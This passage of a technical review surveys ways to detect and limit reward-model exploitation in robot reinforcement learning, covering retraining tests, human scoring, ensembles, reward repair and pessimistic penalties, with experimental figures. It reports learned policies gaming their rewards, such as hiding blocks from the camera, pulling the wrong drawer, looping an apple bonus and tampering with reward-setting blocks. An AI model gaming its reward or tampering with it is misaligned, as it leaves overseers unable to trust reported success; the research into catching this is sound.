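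EPIC has a further problem with learned rewards. Because $S$ and $S'$ are independent, its first step requires the reward model to score impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room, and the model's outputs for these are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect with a simulated reaching arm. A reward model trained on comparisons had a slightly smaller EPIC distance than one trained on numerical labels (0.165 against 0.182, on random movement), but its policies scored 32.8, against 82.3 for the other model's. The paper's alternative, DARD, draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves, and it ranked the two reward models correctly. However, DARD was unreliable when neighbouring transitions had nearly equal rewards, as happens with the smooth rewards and short time steps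 common in robotics.

All these experiments took place in simulation. A team with a physical robot usually has no true reward to compare with the predicted one. One partial exception is a task where the true reward only records whether the robot has reached a goal. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that EPIC becomes much simpler in this case. If the predicted reward also depends only on the state reached, EPIC's first step just subtracts a constant. People could then label images as showing the goal or not, and the EPIC distance could be calculated from the correlation between their labels and the predicted rewards. Used this way, EPIC is another form of accuracy on held-out scores and misses the same errors.

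### Training a second policy

The *retraining test* freezes the reward model and trains a new policy on it from scratch. The reward model fails the test if human ratings or simulator measurements show that the new policy is much worse than the one trained alongside the reward model.

McKinney and colleagues used this test and found that training the original HalfCheetah policy for longer led to worse new policies. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected in 50 rounds. For each length of original training, the team made ten reward models and trained five new policies on each, for 50 runs in all.

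Their two-room world was a grid of 20 by 20 squares. It was tabular, meaning it had few enough states to list them all, and the team calculated new policies directly instead of training them. The new policies that failed there earned almost no return.

Gleave and colleagues found a larger gap in their maze, with rewards learned from demonstrations. Policies trained alongside two of these rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same two rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. EPIC would have flagged both rewards, since each was more than 0.4 from the true one on every sample. The two tests do not always give the same result. In a smaller grid world, McKinney and colleagues saw the EPIC distance grow after 400,000 steps of training without any clear harm to new policies.

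A poor result can also mean that the training algorithm failed on a good reward. Training another policy on the simulator's true reward helps to distinguish this from a flaw in the reward model. A good result can also miss errors in the reward model. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks A first and C second. Every new policy will choose A and pass the test, but if A is blocked, the robot will choose C instead of B.

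Time is the main obstacle to retraining on a physical robot. At 20 seconds per rollout, one training run as long as Luo and colleagues' would take 28 hours, excluding scene resets. All the retraining results described here come from simulation.

### Fresh scores during training

During training, a team can have people score some of the policy's latest rollouts and compare those scores with the predicted reward. This can reveal failures like the one in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), where a policy trained on a vision-language model's rewards for assembling a nut earned more and more predicted reward but never completed the task. The environment supplied the true reward in that experiment, but on a real robot people have to supply it, and the number of scores the team needs depends on how accurate those people are.

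Suppose the reward model classifies 80% of current rollouts as successes, but only 60% really are. Each person gives the wrong mark at random in 15% of cases. If the true success rate is $s$, people will mark a fraction

$$m = 0.15 + 0.70\,s$$

as successes. That is 71% if the reward model is right and 57% if the true rate is 60%, so noise has shrunk the gap from 20 points to 14. The number of scores needed to notice it is about

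$$n = \left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.29} + 0.84\sqrt{0.57 \times 0.43}}{0.71 - 0.57}\right)^2 \approx 70$$

The constants 1.64 and 0.84 set a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Collecting 70 scores on 20-second rollouts means watching about 23 minutes of video. The table gives the number of scores needed in other cases, all with a predicted success rate of 80%.

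| True success rate | No rater errors | 15% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 70 | 230 |
| 70% | 110 | 270 | 920 |

The calculation requires the error rate, which a team can estimate by having two people score the same rollouts. If each person errs independently 15% of the time, they will disagree on $2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85 \approx 26\%$ of the rollouts. This method misses errors that both people make, such as those caused by a blocked camera view.

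Scoring only the rollouts that the model classifies as successes is more efficient. In the example, at least a quarter of these are actually failures, and about 32 scores would be enough to detect the problem. However, this method cannot detect real successes that the model rejects. A team that repeats the test after each of 40 training iterations should expect about two false alarms, so it should confirm any alarm with new rollouts before stopping training.

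Exploitation can be easy to detect. On the physical arm that moved a bowl, 45 of the 51 attempts that RoboReward classified as successes were false positives, so checking the first handful would probably have exposed the problem. But a gap in the overall success rate may not reveal a type of failure that becomes more common while successes also increase, so people should also record how attempts fail.

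### Disagreement among reward models

A team can also train several reward models on the same scores, starting from different random weights, and track how much their predictions differ on current rollouts. This takes more computation but no extra human time. Growing differences suggest that the policy has reached behaviour the scores don't cover.

The method works only if the models make different mistakes. In the grid tasks of Chen and colleagues, some reward models learned a misleading coincidence and others learned the goal, so their predictions should differ when the coincidence no longer accompanies the goal. But if every training comparison contains the same coincidence, as with the coloured cubes of Hwang and colleagues, all the models may learn it and agree. Separately developed models can also make the same error. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both gave high scores to the wrong drawer,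 so comparing them would probably not have revealed the mistake.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one network to find exploits of a single reward model and a second to recognise them from that model's internal activity. The method is designed for language models, and a robot version would have to find exploits through physical or simulated rollouts.

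### Outcome measures outside the reward

The most direct evidence of exploitation comes from measurements that the reward model never receives. Luo and colleagues read the drawer positions from the simulator, while Robometer had only images. In the runs from the second starting policy, they found that successes and wrong-object failures were both already rising at the first checkpoint they evaluated.

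Wrong-object failures exclude rollouts in which the arm opens both drawers, because the task still succeeds. When Luo and colleagues instead counted every rollout that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the increase under Robometer was 15.7 percentage points rather than 10.9.

On a physical robot, a position sensor on each drawer could supply the same information, and a scale under the table could detect spilled food, but each sensor detects only the side effect it was installed for. Sensors also don't remove the need for many rollouts. With 120 physical attempts per reward, the team's estimate of the difference in wrong-object failures was still uncertain by about 10 points either way.

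Teams should also keep these measurements out of the reward. If they penalise weight on the scale, the policy may learn to spill food beside it, and the reading will no longer show the spills.

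## Collecting further scores where the policy goes

When a policy exploits the reward model, the obvious remedy is to have people score some of the rollouts that show the exploit, refit the reward model to the old and new scores together, and train a new policy with it. Cabi and colleagues usually needed two or three rounds of this per task. Annotators sketched rewards for randomly chosen demonstrations in the first round, and mostly for rollouts of the trained policies in later rounds. For stacking, the first policy picked up the green block but dropped it, the second tried to place it on the red one, and the third succeeded. Each round also added rollouts to the training data, so better rewards may not explain all of the improvement.

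### Why one round is rarely enough

Each round of scoring corrects the exploit that the current policy uses but leaves the next one in place. Suppose the reward model gives 0.95 to hovering over the block, 0.9 to hiding it from the camera, 0.85 to leaning it against its neighbour and 0.8 to stacking it correctly. A fully optimised policy hovers. Once people have scored hovering, the next policy hides the block, and the one after that leans it. Even though every correction works, only the fourth policy stacks the block correctly.

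Refitting can also create errors, because all predictions depend on the same network weights. If the gripper happened to be open in every newly scored failure, the refitted model may learn to reward a closed gripper. The new scores contain rater errors too.

The clearest evidence of new exploits replacing old ones comes from language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 30,000 comparisons. Its developers then added about 15,000 comparisons that targeted known exploits. Test accuracy stayed about the same, and the next policy exploited the model again, mostly in new ways. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds of new comparisons with simulated robots and still got poor policies.

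A team must also keep the old scores, or exploits it has already corrected may return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) analyses this kind of loop as a game in which one player fits the reward model to all the human data collected so far.

### What a round costs on a robot

Scoring can take little time. For the USB task, Cabi and colleagues had an annotator correct the reward model while the policy was training, instead of between rounds. This added about 65 sketches, compared with up to 1,900 of the task's 15-second episodes in eight hours, so it took more robot time than annotation time.

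The loop also requires the robot to perform the exploit before anyone can score it. This is harmless if the arm hides a block from the camera, but not if it presses a tool into a person's skin or drops a glass.

### Scoring behaviour that never happened

Rahtz and colleagues showed people bad behaviour without having an agent perform it. They trained a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts future camera images from past images and planned actions, and used it to generate video clips for people to score.

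Their agent moves around a simulated 3D arena and collects three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks sets the reward that a standard learning agent receives, so such an agent can corrupt its reward by pushing them apart. The procedure was as follows:

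1. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, trying to avoid the hazards. The team trained the dynamics model on their 15,000 recordings.
2. The dynamics model generated 500 clips from random actions. One contractor sketched rewards for them in eight hours, and the team fitted a reward model.
3. The team searched for actions that would make the predicted reward as high or as low as possible. Both models are neural networks, so a program can calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted reward, and adjust the actions step by step. This produced 100 clips with very high predicted rewards and 100 with very low ones.
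4. One contractor sketched these 200 clips in two hours, and the team refitted the reward model.
5. The agent entered the real arena. Every 50 steps, it imagined 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each, chose the one with the highest predicted return and carried out its first half.

Scoring the clips reveals wrongly high rewards before the agent can exploit them, as well as wrongly low rewards that would discourage acceptable behaviour. Scoring took only ten of the 170 hours of human work, and people spent the rest making recordings for the dynamics model.

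In the arena with the open edge, the agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three but fell off more than 900 times during training even in the best case. The new method reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and contractors caused all the remaining ones by mistake while recording. In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent mostly tampered with the blocks, and only the new method could do the task.

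These results don't show how much the 200 targeted clips contributed. Performance levelled off at about 250 sketches, but the team varied the size of the whole set and didn't compare targeted clips with the same number of random ones.

The search also missed an exploit. The team had added a hand-written bonus of 100 for each apple eaten, and counted an apple as eaten when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 within 15 steps. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away and looked back, collecting the bonus repeatedly. The search could not find this exploit because it used only the reward model's output, which did not include the bonus.

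Another limit is the quality of the generated video. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours, which made them hard to score. A robot version would also have to predict contact and slipping correctly. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe state differs only slightly from one in which the cup breaks. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups instead, in the hope that the dynamics model generalises.

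### Which recorded states to score

A team with a large store of recordings has to decide which to score. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice in small simulated worlds. The learner could see the true reward for only a fixed share of the states. It replaced the missing rewards with zero or the lowest possible reward, then trained a policy on the recordings.

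The table shows the average return when the learner saw rewards for 30% of the states. Higher is better. The guided strategy starts with states that are common in the recordings and gradually shifts to those that lead to the most valuable state found so far.

| How states are chosen | Walk beside a cliff | Two rooms | Branching tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, all equally likely | −1,275 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
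| By frequency in the recordings | −462 | 0.1 | 11.8 |
| By frequency under the latest policy | −93 | 0.1 | 12.6 |
| Guided | −370 | 0.1 | 12.8 |

In the cliff environment, labelling states that the latest policy visits worked far better than the other strategies, probably because missing rewards count as zero, which makes an unlabelled cliff look harmless. The policy then walks off the edge, so states there are likely to be labelled next. In the two-room environment, the same strategy did worse than choosing states at random. The recordings contain few visits to the doorway, and if the policy rarely reaches it, the strategy rarely selects it for labelling.

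Chaudhari and colleagues also looked for the best possible selections by training many policies and measuring their true returns. Adding one state at a time, always the one that helped most, came close to the optimum. Choosing 25 of 50 states this way takes at most 1,250 trial policies, while trying every combination would take about $10^{14}$. Even 1,250 is far too many for a physical robot, but the selections have a useful pattern. They include penalty states even when the budget is small, along with states on good routes and nearby states from which the policy can recover. A robot team could imitate this by scoring dangerous failures and near misses first, although they are rare.

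These experiments used no reward model, so no network could extrapolate high rewards to unlabelled states. With a reward model, it would also make sense to collect human scores for states where the predicted reward is suspiciously high.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

If a reward is mostly right, people may need to correct only its mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written reward $r_0$ and learn a correction $g$ from comparisons:

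$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s') = r_0(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s')$$

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy and a *reference policy*, which might follow simple rules or imitate people.
3. Have people compare rollouts from the two policies.
4. Refit $g$ to all comparisons collected so far.

In one test world, an agent should water tomatoes, but the hand-written reward counts all the tomatoes as watered when the agent visits the sprinkler. The trained policy therefore neglects the watering. The reference policy waters some of the tomatoes, so its rollouts win the comparisons with the trained policy's.

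A comparison doesn't determine which of the two rewards to change. If the exploit has a return of 10 and the reference rollout 6, the correction could add more than 4 to the reference rollout or subtract more than 4 from the exploit. Adding reward would also encourage the reference policy's mistakes. PBRR therefore favours subtraction, by adding two penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{right pairs}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\right] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{wrong pairs}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\text{preferred})^2\right]$$

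Here $g(A)$ is the total correction over rollout $A$. When $r_0$ already ranks a pair correctly, the $\lambda_1$ penalty discourages any correction. When $r_0$ ranks a pair wrongly, the $\lambda_2$ penalty discourages correcting the preferred rollout, so most of the correction applies to the rejected one. Both penalties shrink over the rounds, which allows the method to raise a reward that is too low.

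Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the tomatoes and on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. A program supplied the comparisons. After two rounds, PBRR performed much better than every alternative except in traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. The alternatives included a similar correction method that others had developed for robot manipulation, which lacks the reference policy and the extra penalties. PBRR also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy. However, each result averages only three training runs, and in insulin dosing, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

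The team also proved a bound on *regret*, the total amount by which the policies tried over $T$ rounds fall short of the best one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$:

$$\text{Regret}_T \le K\sqrt{T}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T} \le \frac{K}{\sqrt{T}}$$

A hundred times as many rounds would cut the bound on the average shortfall to a tenth. The constant $K$ grows with the number of features that describe a rollout. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of these features, that the team knows the features, and that rater errors follow the Bradley–Terry model.

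The bound also applies only to a version of PBRR that sometimes explores deliberately. When comparing the trained and reference policies would give too little information, this version looks among the policies that could still be the best and compares the two whose difference is most uncertain. The team left this step out of the experiments because it is impractical for complex rewards. They proved a weaker guarantee for the version they tested. Once a new round no longer changes the policy, the policy is at least as good as the reference, provided that people compare every pair of rollouts without error and judge them by how far each action falls short of the best one.

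### Refitting without new scores

Old scores can also be reused when the policy moves, by giving more weight to those that resemble its current behaviour. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developed such a method for language models. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that produced the scored rollouts and $\pi_i$ the current policy. When refitting the reward model, they weight each comparison between $A$ and $B$ by

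$$w = \frac{\pi_i(A)\,\pi_i(B)}{\pi_1(A)\,\pi_1(B)}$$

If the current policy produces each behaviour in a comparison three times as often as the original policy did, that comparison counts nine times as much in training the reward model. A small reward model that can't be accurate everywhere then becomes more accurate on the behaviour the current policy produces.

The team trained language models to summarise posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. For the smallest model, the refitting method raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6%. The method also measures the KL penalty from the policy at the latest refitting stage instead of the original policy. In a separate set of single runs, the full method raised the share from 59.6% to 71.7%, while changing the KL penalty without any refitting raised it to 67.5%, about two thirds of the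 gain.

The weights themselves can only have had a small effect, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying too much. Even a weight of a million becomes 1.014. They used the full weights only in a two-dimensional demonstration, where three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum.

The weights would vary even more for robots. If the current policy is 5% more likely than the old one to take each action in a 200-step rollout, the rollout's weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. The method also requires the probability that the original policy would produce each rollout, which is unknown when a person steers the arm. Above all, reweighting can't add information about an exploit that no scored rollout contains.

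### Human corrections during robot training

Several robot systems from 2026 collect judgements from people who are already supervising the training. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to recognise success from camera images and updates it while the robot learns. A person confirms each success they see, and the confirmed images become positive examples. All other images become weak negative examples, including those the network classified as successes. This corrects false positives without extra labelling and prevents the network from training on them as successes.

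Under this rule, an image of a real success becomes a negative example if the network detects the success before the person confirms it. Missed confirmations can also distort the reward unevenly. If people confirm 90% of successes in bright light but only 50% in dim light, a dim image that definitely shows a success gets a score of about 0.5, the same as a bright image with a 56% chance of showing one. The system also does not update the rewards of stored transitions, so earlier false positives continue to influence training.

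Zhang and colleagues tested the method with two types of robot arm on six tasks, including inserting memory modules and wiping a table. After the lighting changed, the updated network came to agree with the human confirmations again, while a fixed one still agreed poorly with them. This comparison measures agreement with the confirmations, not how often the network is right.

Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, instead trained a humanoid robot with a reward model that they left unchanged for two training cycles, each with 100 rollouts per task. To build the reward model, they first collected 100 human comparisons of demonstrations and early rollouts. A vision-language model then proposed several reward sequences for each rollout, and the team trained the reward model on the sequences that agreed best with the comparisons. The robot's success rate reached nearly 100% on three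 tasks, including packing a box and passing a plate between its hands.

A reward model doesn't always need refitting. Here, the policy learned by imitating recorded motions, and those that scored in the top 30% among motions from similar situations were labelled. Each cycle restarted from the original model. Both choices probably kept the policy closer to familiar behaviour than unrestricted reinforcement learning would have. Two cycles may also have been too few for serious exploitation of the reward model to develop.

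People can also take over when a robot goes wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, treat each takeover as a comparison in which the person's action is preferred to the policy's. Their method, PACT, changes the network that estimates future return, not the reward model. If this network values the policy's action at 0.8 and the person's at 0.6, PACT subtracts up to 0.2 from the training targets for the actions that led to the takeover. A separate model identifies these actions by detecting a drop in task progress.

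On five real-robot tasks, PACT raised average success from 58.0% with an existing method to 82.5%, and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. That is still a lot of supervision, and correction starts only when someone sees a reason to step in.

### Finding an exploit before the robot performs it

The table compares what people judge in each method and whether this can expose an exploit in time.

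| Method | What people judge | Can it expose an exploit before the robot performs it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sketching | Rollouts of the latest policy | No |
| Generated clips | Imagined behaviour with extreme predicted rewards | Yes, if the dynamics model can depict it |
| Choosing recorded states | States in the store | Only if a recording contains it |
| Reward repair (PBRR) | Rollouts of the trained and reference policies | Only if the policy runs in a simulator first |
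| Importance weights | Nothing new | No |
| Success confirmations (EvoHIL) | Successes during training | No |
| Fixed calibration (CLIFT) | Demonstrations and early rollouts | Only if an early rollout contains it |
| Takeovers (PACT) | The robot's actions as they happen | No, but a person can interrupt it |

Only the generated clips involve actively searching for behaviour that the reward model overrates and that no robot has yet performed. They also need by far the most preparation, and Rahtz and colleagues left testing the method on a physical robot to others.

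A team with a large store could try a less laborious search, in which people check the recorded moments with the highest predicted rewards. In DeepMind's store of seven million steps, the top 0.1% is 7,000 frames. At 300 frames a minute, checking them would take about 23 minutes, although scattered frames would take longer than continuous video. The random motion in that store would help, because it includes states that a competent demonstrator would avoid. This search can't find behaviour that first appears under a new policy.

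If a simulator exists, the team can train a policy there first and have people score its rollouts. The drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests this can work, since the simulated arm learned to pull the wrong drawer before the physical arm did. But if the simulator doesn't model spilled food, for example, the people scoring rollouts won't see that a policy has learned to spill it.

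## Discounting doubtful rewards and restraining the policy

If people can't score new behaviour before the robot learns to exploit errors in the reward model, a team can make training more cautious. It can lower the reward wherever the reward model seems unreliable, or keep the policy close to behaviour that people have already seen. With either method, the robot may also lose good behaviour that nobody scored.

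The gripper on the 100 cm rail illustrates the trade-off in using a cautious policy. People scored positions up to 60 cm, and the reward model predicts a reward of $x/60$ everywhere. If the target is at 60 cm, a policy that maximises predicted reward moves to the end of the rail and earns a true reward of 0.33, while a cautious policy stops at 60 cm and earns 1. If the target is at 90 cm, the true reward keeps rising to 1.5 there. The first policy then overshoots by 10 cm and earns 1.33, while the cautious one still earns 1. Caution gains 0.67 in the first case and loses 0.33 in the second, so it gives a higher expected reward if the first case has a probability above one third. The scores are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one applies.

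### A filter for unfamiliar states

Xu and Denil reduced false rewards in simulation with a second network, which decides whether to trust the reward model in a given state. Their method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary reward model $\hat r$ on the scored states.
2. Treat the scored states as examples of reliable predictions, since the team can check the model's error on them.
3. Treat the robot's own experience during policy training as unlabelled, because it mixes reliable and unreliable states.
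4. Train the filter $D$ on both sets, and keep training it as new experience arrives.
5. Give the policy the predicted reward if $D(s) > 0.5$, and zero otherwise.

Giving doubtful states a reward of zero steers the policy away from them only if other rewards are positive. If the rule subtracts one point per step, a doubtful state would receive a higher reward than an ordinary one, so a team would first have to shift its rewards above zero.

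Labelling all of the robot's experience as unreliable would be simpler, but the robot would end up with no reward even for success. As the policy improves, the robot visits more and more states like the good ones in the scored data. A network trained to reject the robot's states anyway will learn to separate the two sets by irrelevant details.

The filter's loss avoids this with an assumption about the mixture. Let $\eta$ be the share of the robot's experience that is reliable. Write $L_1$ for the average loss when the correct answer is "reliable" and $L_0$ for the average loss when it is "unreliable". If the reliable part of the experience resembles the scored states, then

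$$L_0(\text{experience}) = \eta\,L_0(\text{scored}) + (1-\eta)\,L_0(\text{unreliable})$$

Rearranging this gives the loss on unreliable states, although nobody has identified any. The full loss is

$$L = \eta\,L_1(\text{scored}) + \max\{-\delta,\ L_0(\text{experience}) - \eta\,L_0(\text{scored})\}$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for chance variation between training batches.

For example, take $\eta = 0.5$ and count errors instead of losses. If the filter accepts 90% of scored states and 50% of the robot's experience, the difference is $0.50 - 0.5 \times 0.90 = 0.05$. Half of the experience is unreliable, so a difference of 0.05 means the filter wrongly accepts 10% of that half. If the filter accepted only 40% of the experience, the difference would be −0.05. An error rate can't be negative, so this would suggest that the network had memorised the scored states. Because of the maximum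 in the loss, pushing the difference further below zero doesn't reduce the loss.

Xu and Denil ran each method five times per task. In walking, a policy trained on the plain reward model soon stopped improving, while one trained with the filter did well. In lifting, the filtered reward worked about as well as training on the true reward, and no other method did nearly as well. In stacking, the filter that treated all experience as unreliable performed comparably at first but then got worse, while the positive-unlabelled filter reached the best possible performance.

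With the filter, the lifting policy still performed almost optimally when the other objects in the tray had different shapes during policy training than in the labelled recordings.

The team had to find $\eta$ by trial, and 0.5 worked best for lifting. The right value should rise as the policy improves, but the team kept it fixed in the experiments. Continuing to train the filter probably matters too, since the fixed penalty network of Tien and colleagues made exploitation worse. The filter's main limitation with human scores is that it treats every scored state as reliable. If people gave high scores to a gripper that only appeared to hold the object, the filter would let those rewards through.

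*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of loss for offline training, but its classifier is itself the reward model. Successful demonstrations are the positive examples, and stored episodes of mixed quality are the unlabelled ones. The reward measures how much a state resembles success. The policy copies a stored action only if a value network rates it above the policy's own choice.

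They tested this on four tasks with a simulated arm. Each task had 8,000 episodes, of which 161 to 298 served as demonstrations. The table shows average returns on two of the tasks.

| Training | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Classifier, stored episodes as failures | 173 | 232 |
| Classifier, stored episodes as unlabelled | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

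This method needs no human scores, but it can't learn how people would rank two failures. It also gives little reward to a good solution that looks different from the demonstrations.

### Taking the lowest of several predictions

A team can also train several reward models from different random weights and use the lowest prediction for each state. If five models each overrated one state in five, independently of one another, all five would overrate only one state in 3,125.

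Xu and Denil compared their filter with this method. In walking, using the minimum prediction did better than using a single model at first, but then the policy deteriorated because it had reached states where none of the models was reliable. In lifting, the minimum was no better than a single model. The rail example suggests why. Five networks trained on scores for positions up to 60 cm might predict between 1.5 and 1.8 at the far end. Their minimum is 1.5, well above the 1 they predict at 60 cm, so the policy still moves to the far end.

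In McKinney and colleagues' two-room world, averaging five networks was enough to remove the failures, presumably because the networks' errors were in different places.

Averages and minimums are two settings of one formula, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed for language models. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the KL penalty and the average runs over the models' predictions $r$, the cautious reward is

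$$\tilde r = -\lambda \ln\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

Suppose three models predict 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With a very strong penalty, the formula gives their mean, 0.6. It gives 0.46 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.21 at $\lambda = 0.1$, and it approaches the minimum of 0.1 as the penalty approaches zero. So the less a team restrains the policy, the more weight it should give to the lowest prediction. But if all three models wrongly predict 0.9, the formula gives 0.9 for every $\lambda$.

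*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), also about language models, instead subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from the predicted reward. The method therefore depends on how well that estimate identifies unfamiliar outputs.

### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

Many reward functions can fit the same scores, so a team can look for one that gives little credit to behaviour the scores don't support. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, did this for language models. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeatedly picks the answer it scores highest among 64 candidates. It then lowers that answer's score relative to one from a reference policy, while still fitting the original comparisons. It minimises

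$$\big[\hat J(\text{highest-scoring choice}) - \hat J(\text{reference policy})\big] + b\,L(\hat r)$$

where $L$ is the error on the comparisons and $b$ sets how closely the model must fit them. On the rail, a reward that turns down after 60 cm fits the scores as well as one that keeps rising, and it gives the gripper no reason to go further. PET would favour it.

The team trained models to summarise posts, and another language model judged the results against summaries written by people. The table shows how often the trained model won, with its KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

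| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Pessimism prevented the collapse and let the policy move much further from its starting point. On this task, though, the improvement over an ordinary reward with a KL penalty was only 0.6 percentage points. Combining pessimism with the KL penalty was worse than using either alone.

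PET's guarantee has a coverage condition. It compares the resulting policy with any other that selects from the same candidates using some reward model. With $N$ comparisons, the shortfall is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\mathcal C^2 + 1}{\sqrt N}$$

Here $\mathcal C$ measures how badly a reward model could misjudge the other policy relative to its error on the comparisons. If $\mathcal C$ rises from 1 to 10, keeping the same bound requires about 2,500 times as many comparisons. If a model could fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about the other policy, $\mathcal C$ is infinite and the guarantee provides no finite bound. The proof also assumes that the model can represent the true reward.

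All of this evidence comes from text. A robot team would need a simulator or recorded motions to supply the 64 candidates.

### Penalising actions or visited states

Language-model training usually restrains the policy by penalising changes in its actions. In each state, the penalty compares how likely the new policy and the starting policy are to take each action. For a robot, small changes can pass this comparison and still add up. Take again the arm that drifts an extra millimetre per step. If its movements already vary randomly by 5 mm, the KL divergence per step is only

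$$\frac{1^2}{2 \times 5^2} = 0.02$$

After 200 steps, the arm is 20 cm off course on average, while random variation alone would typically move it about 7 cm. A penalty on visited states would reflect this change in where the arm spends its time.

*Correlated Proxies* develops such a penalty from its definition of reward hacking, in which training on a correlated reward leaves the policy worse than the starting policy $\pi_0$. The correlation, taken over the states and actions of $\pi_0$, must be positive:

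$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\hat r - \hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma}\cdot\frac{r^* - J(\pi_0)}{\sigma^*}\right] > 0$$

Here $\hat J$ and $J$ are the average predicted and true reward per step, and $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma^*$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. A traffic simulation gives an example of reward hacking in this sense. A few automated cars are supposed to shorten everyone's journey, and average speed is a sensible substitute for journey time when people drive. But when training maximises average speed, the automated cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them never get on.

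The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in states that the starting policy never visits, so a reward model with severe delusions can still satisfy it. The proposed training objective therefore charges the policy for going to such states:

$$\hat J(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average coverage ratio between the new and the starting policy, minus one. A better reward model needs a smaller penalty, with $\lambda = 0.8\,\hat\sigma$ for a correlation of 0.6 and $0.31\,\hat\sigma$ for 0.95. If the predicted gain over the starting policy exceeds the penalty, the true return must have risen too. *Correlated Proxies* also proves that penalties on actions can almost never give this guarantee.

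Chi-squared divergence is more sensitive to rare states than KL divergence is. If the new policy visits one state 1,000 times as often as the starting policy does, and another 10 times as often, the KL penalty per visit is about three times as high for the first state, while the chi-squared penalty is about 100 times as high.

The visiting frequencies can't be calculated directly, so a discriminator network estimates the ratio, and training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs in four simulations, none of which involves a physical robot.

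| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic rules | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

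Both penalties prevented the collapse. They differed in how much improvement they allowed, and the difference was largest in insulin dosing, where small changes in dose accumulate. But the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a robot team usually can't do.

### Preparing for the worst possible true reward

The definition leaves many candidates for the true reward, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains the policy for the worst of them. Put both rewards on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy. The true reward is then $\kappa$ times the predicted reward plus $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$ times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with it. If the new policy raises the predicted reward by $g$, the unknown part can fall by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$. In the worst case, the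 true gain is

$$\kappa\,g - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

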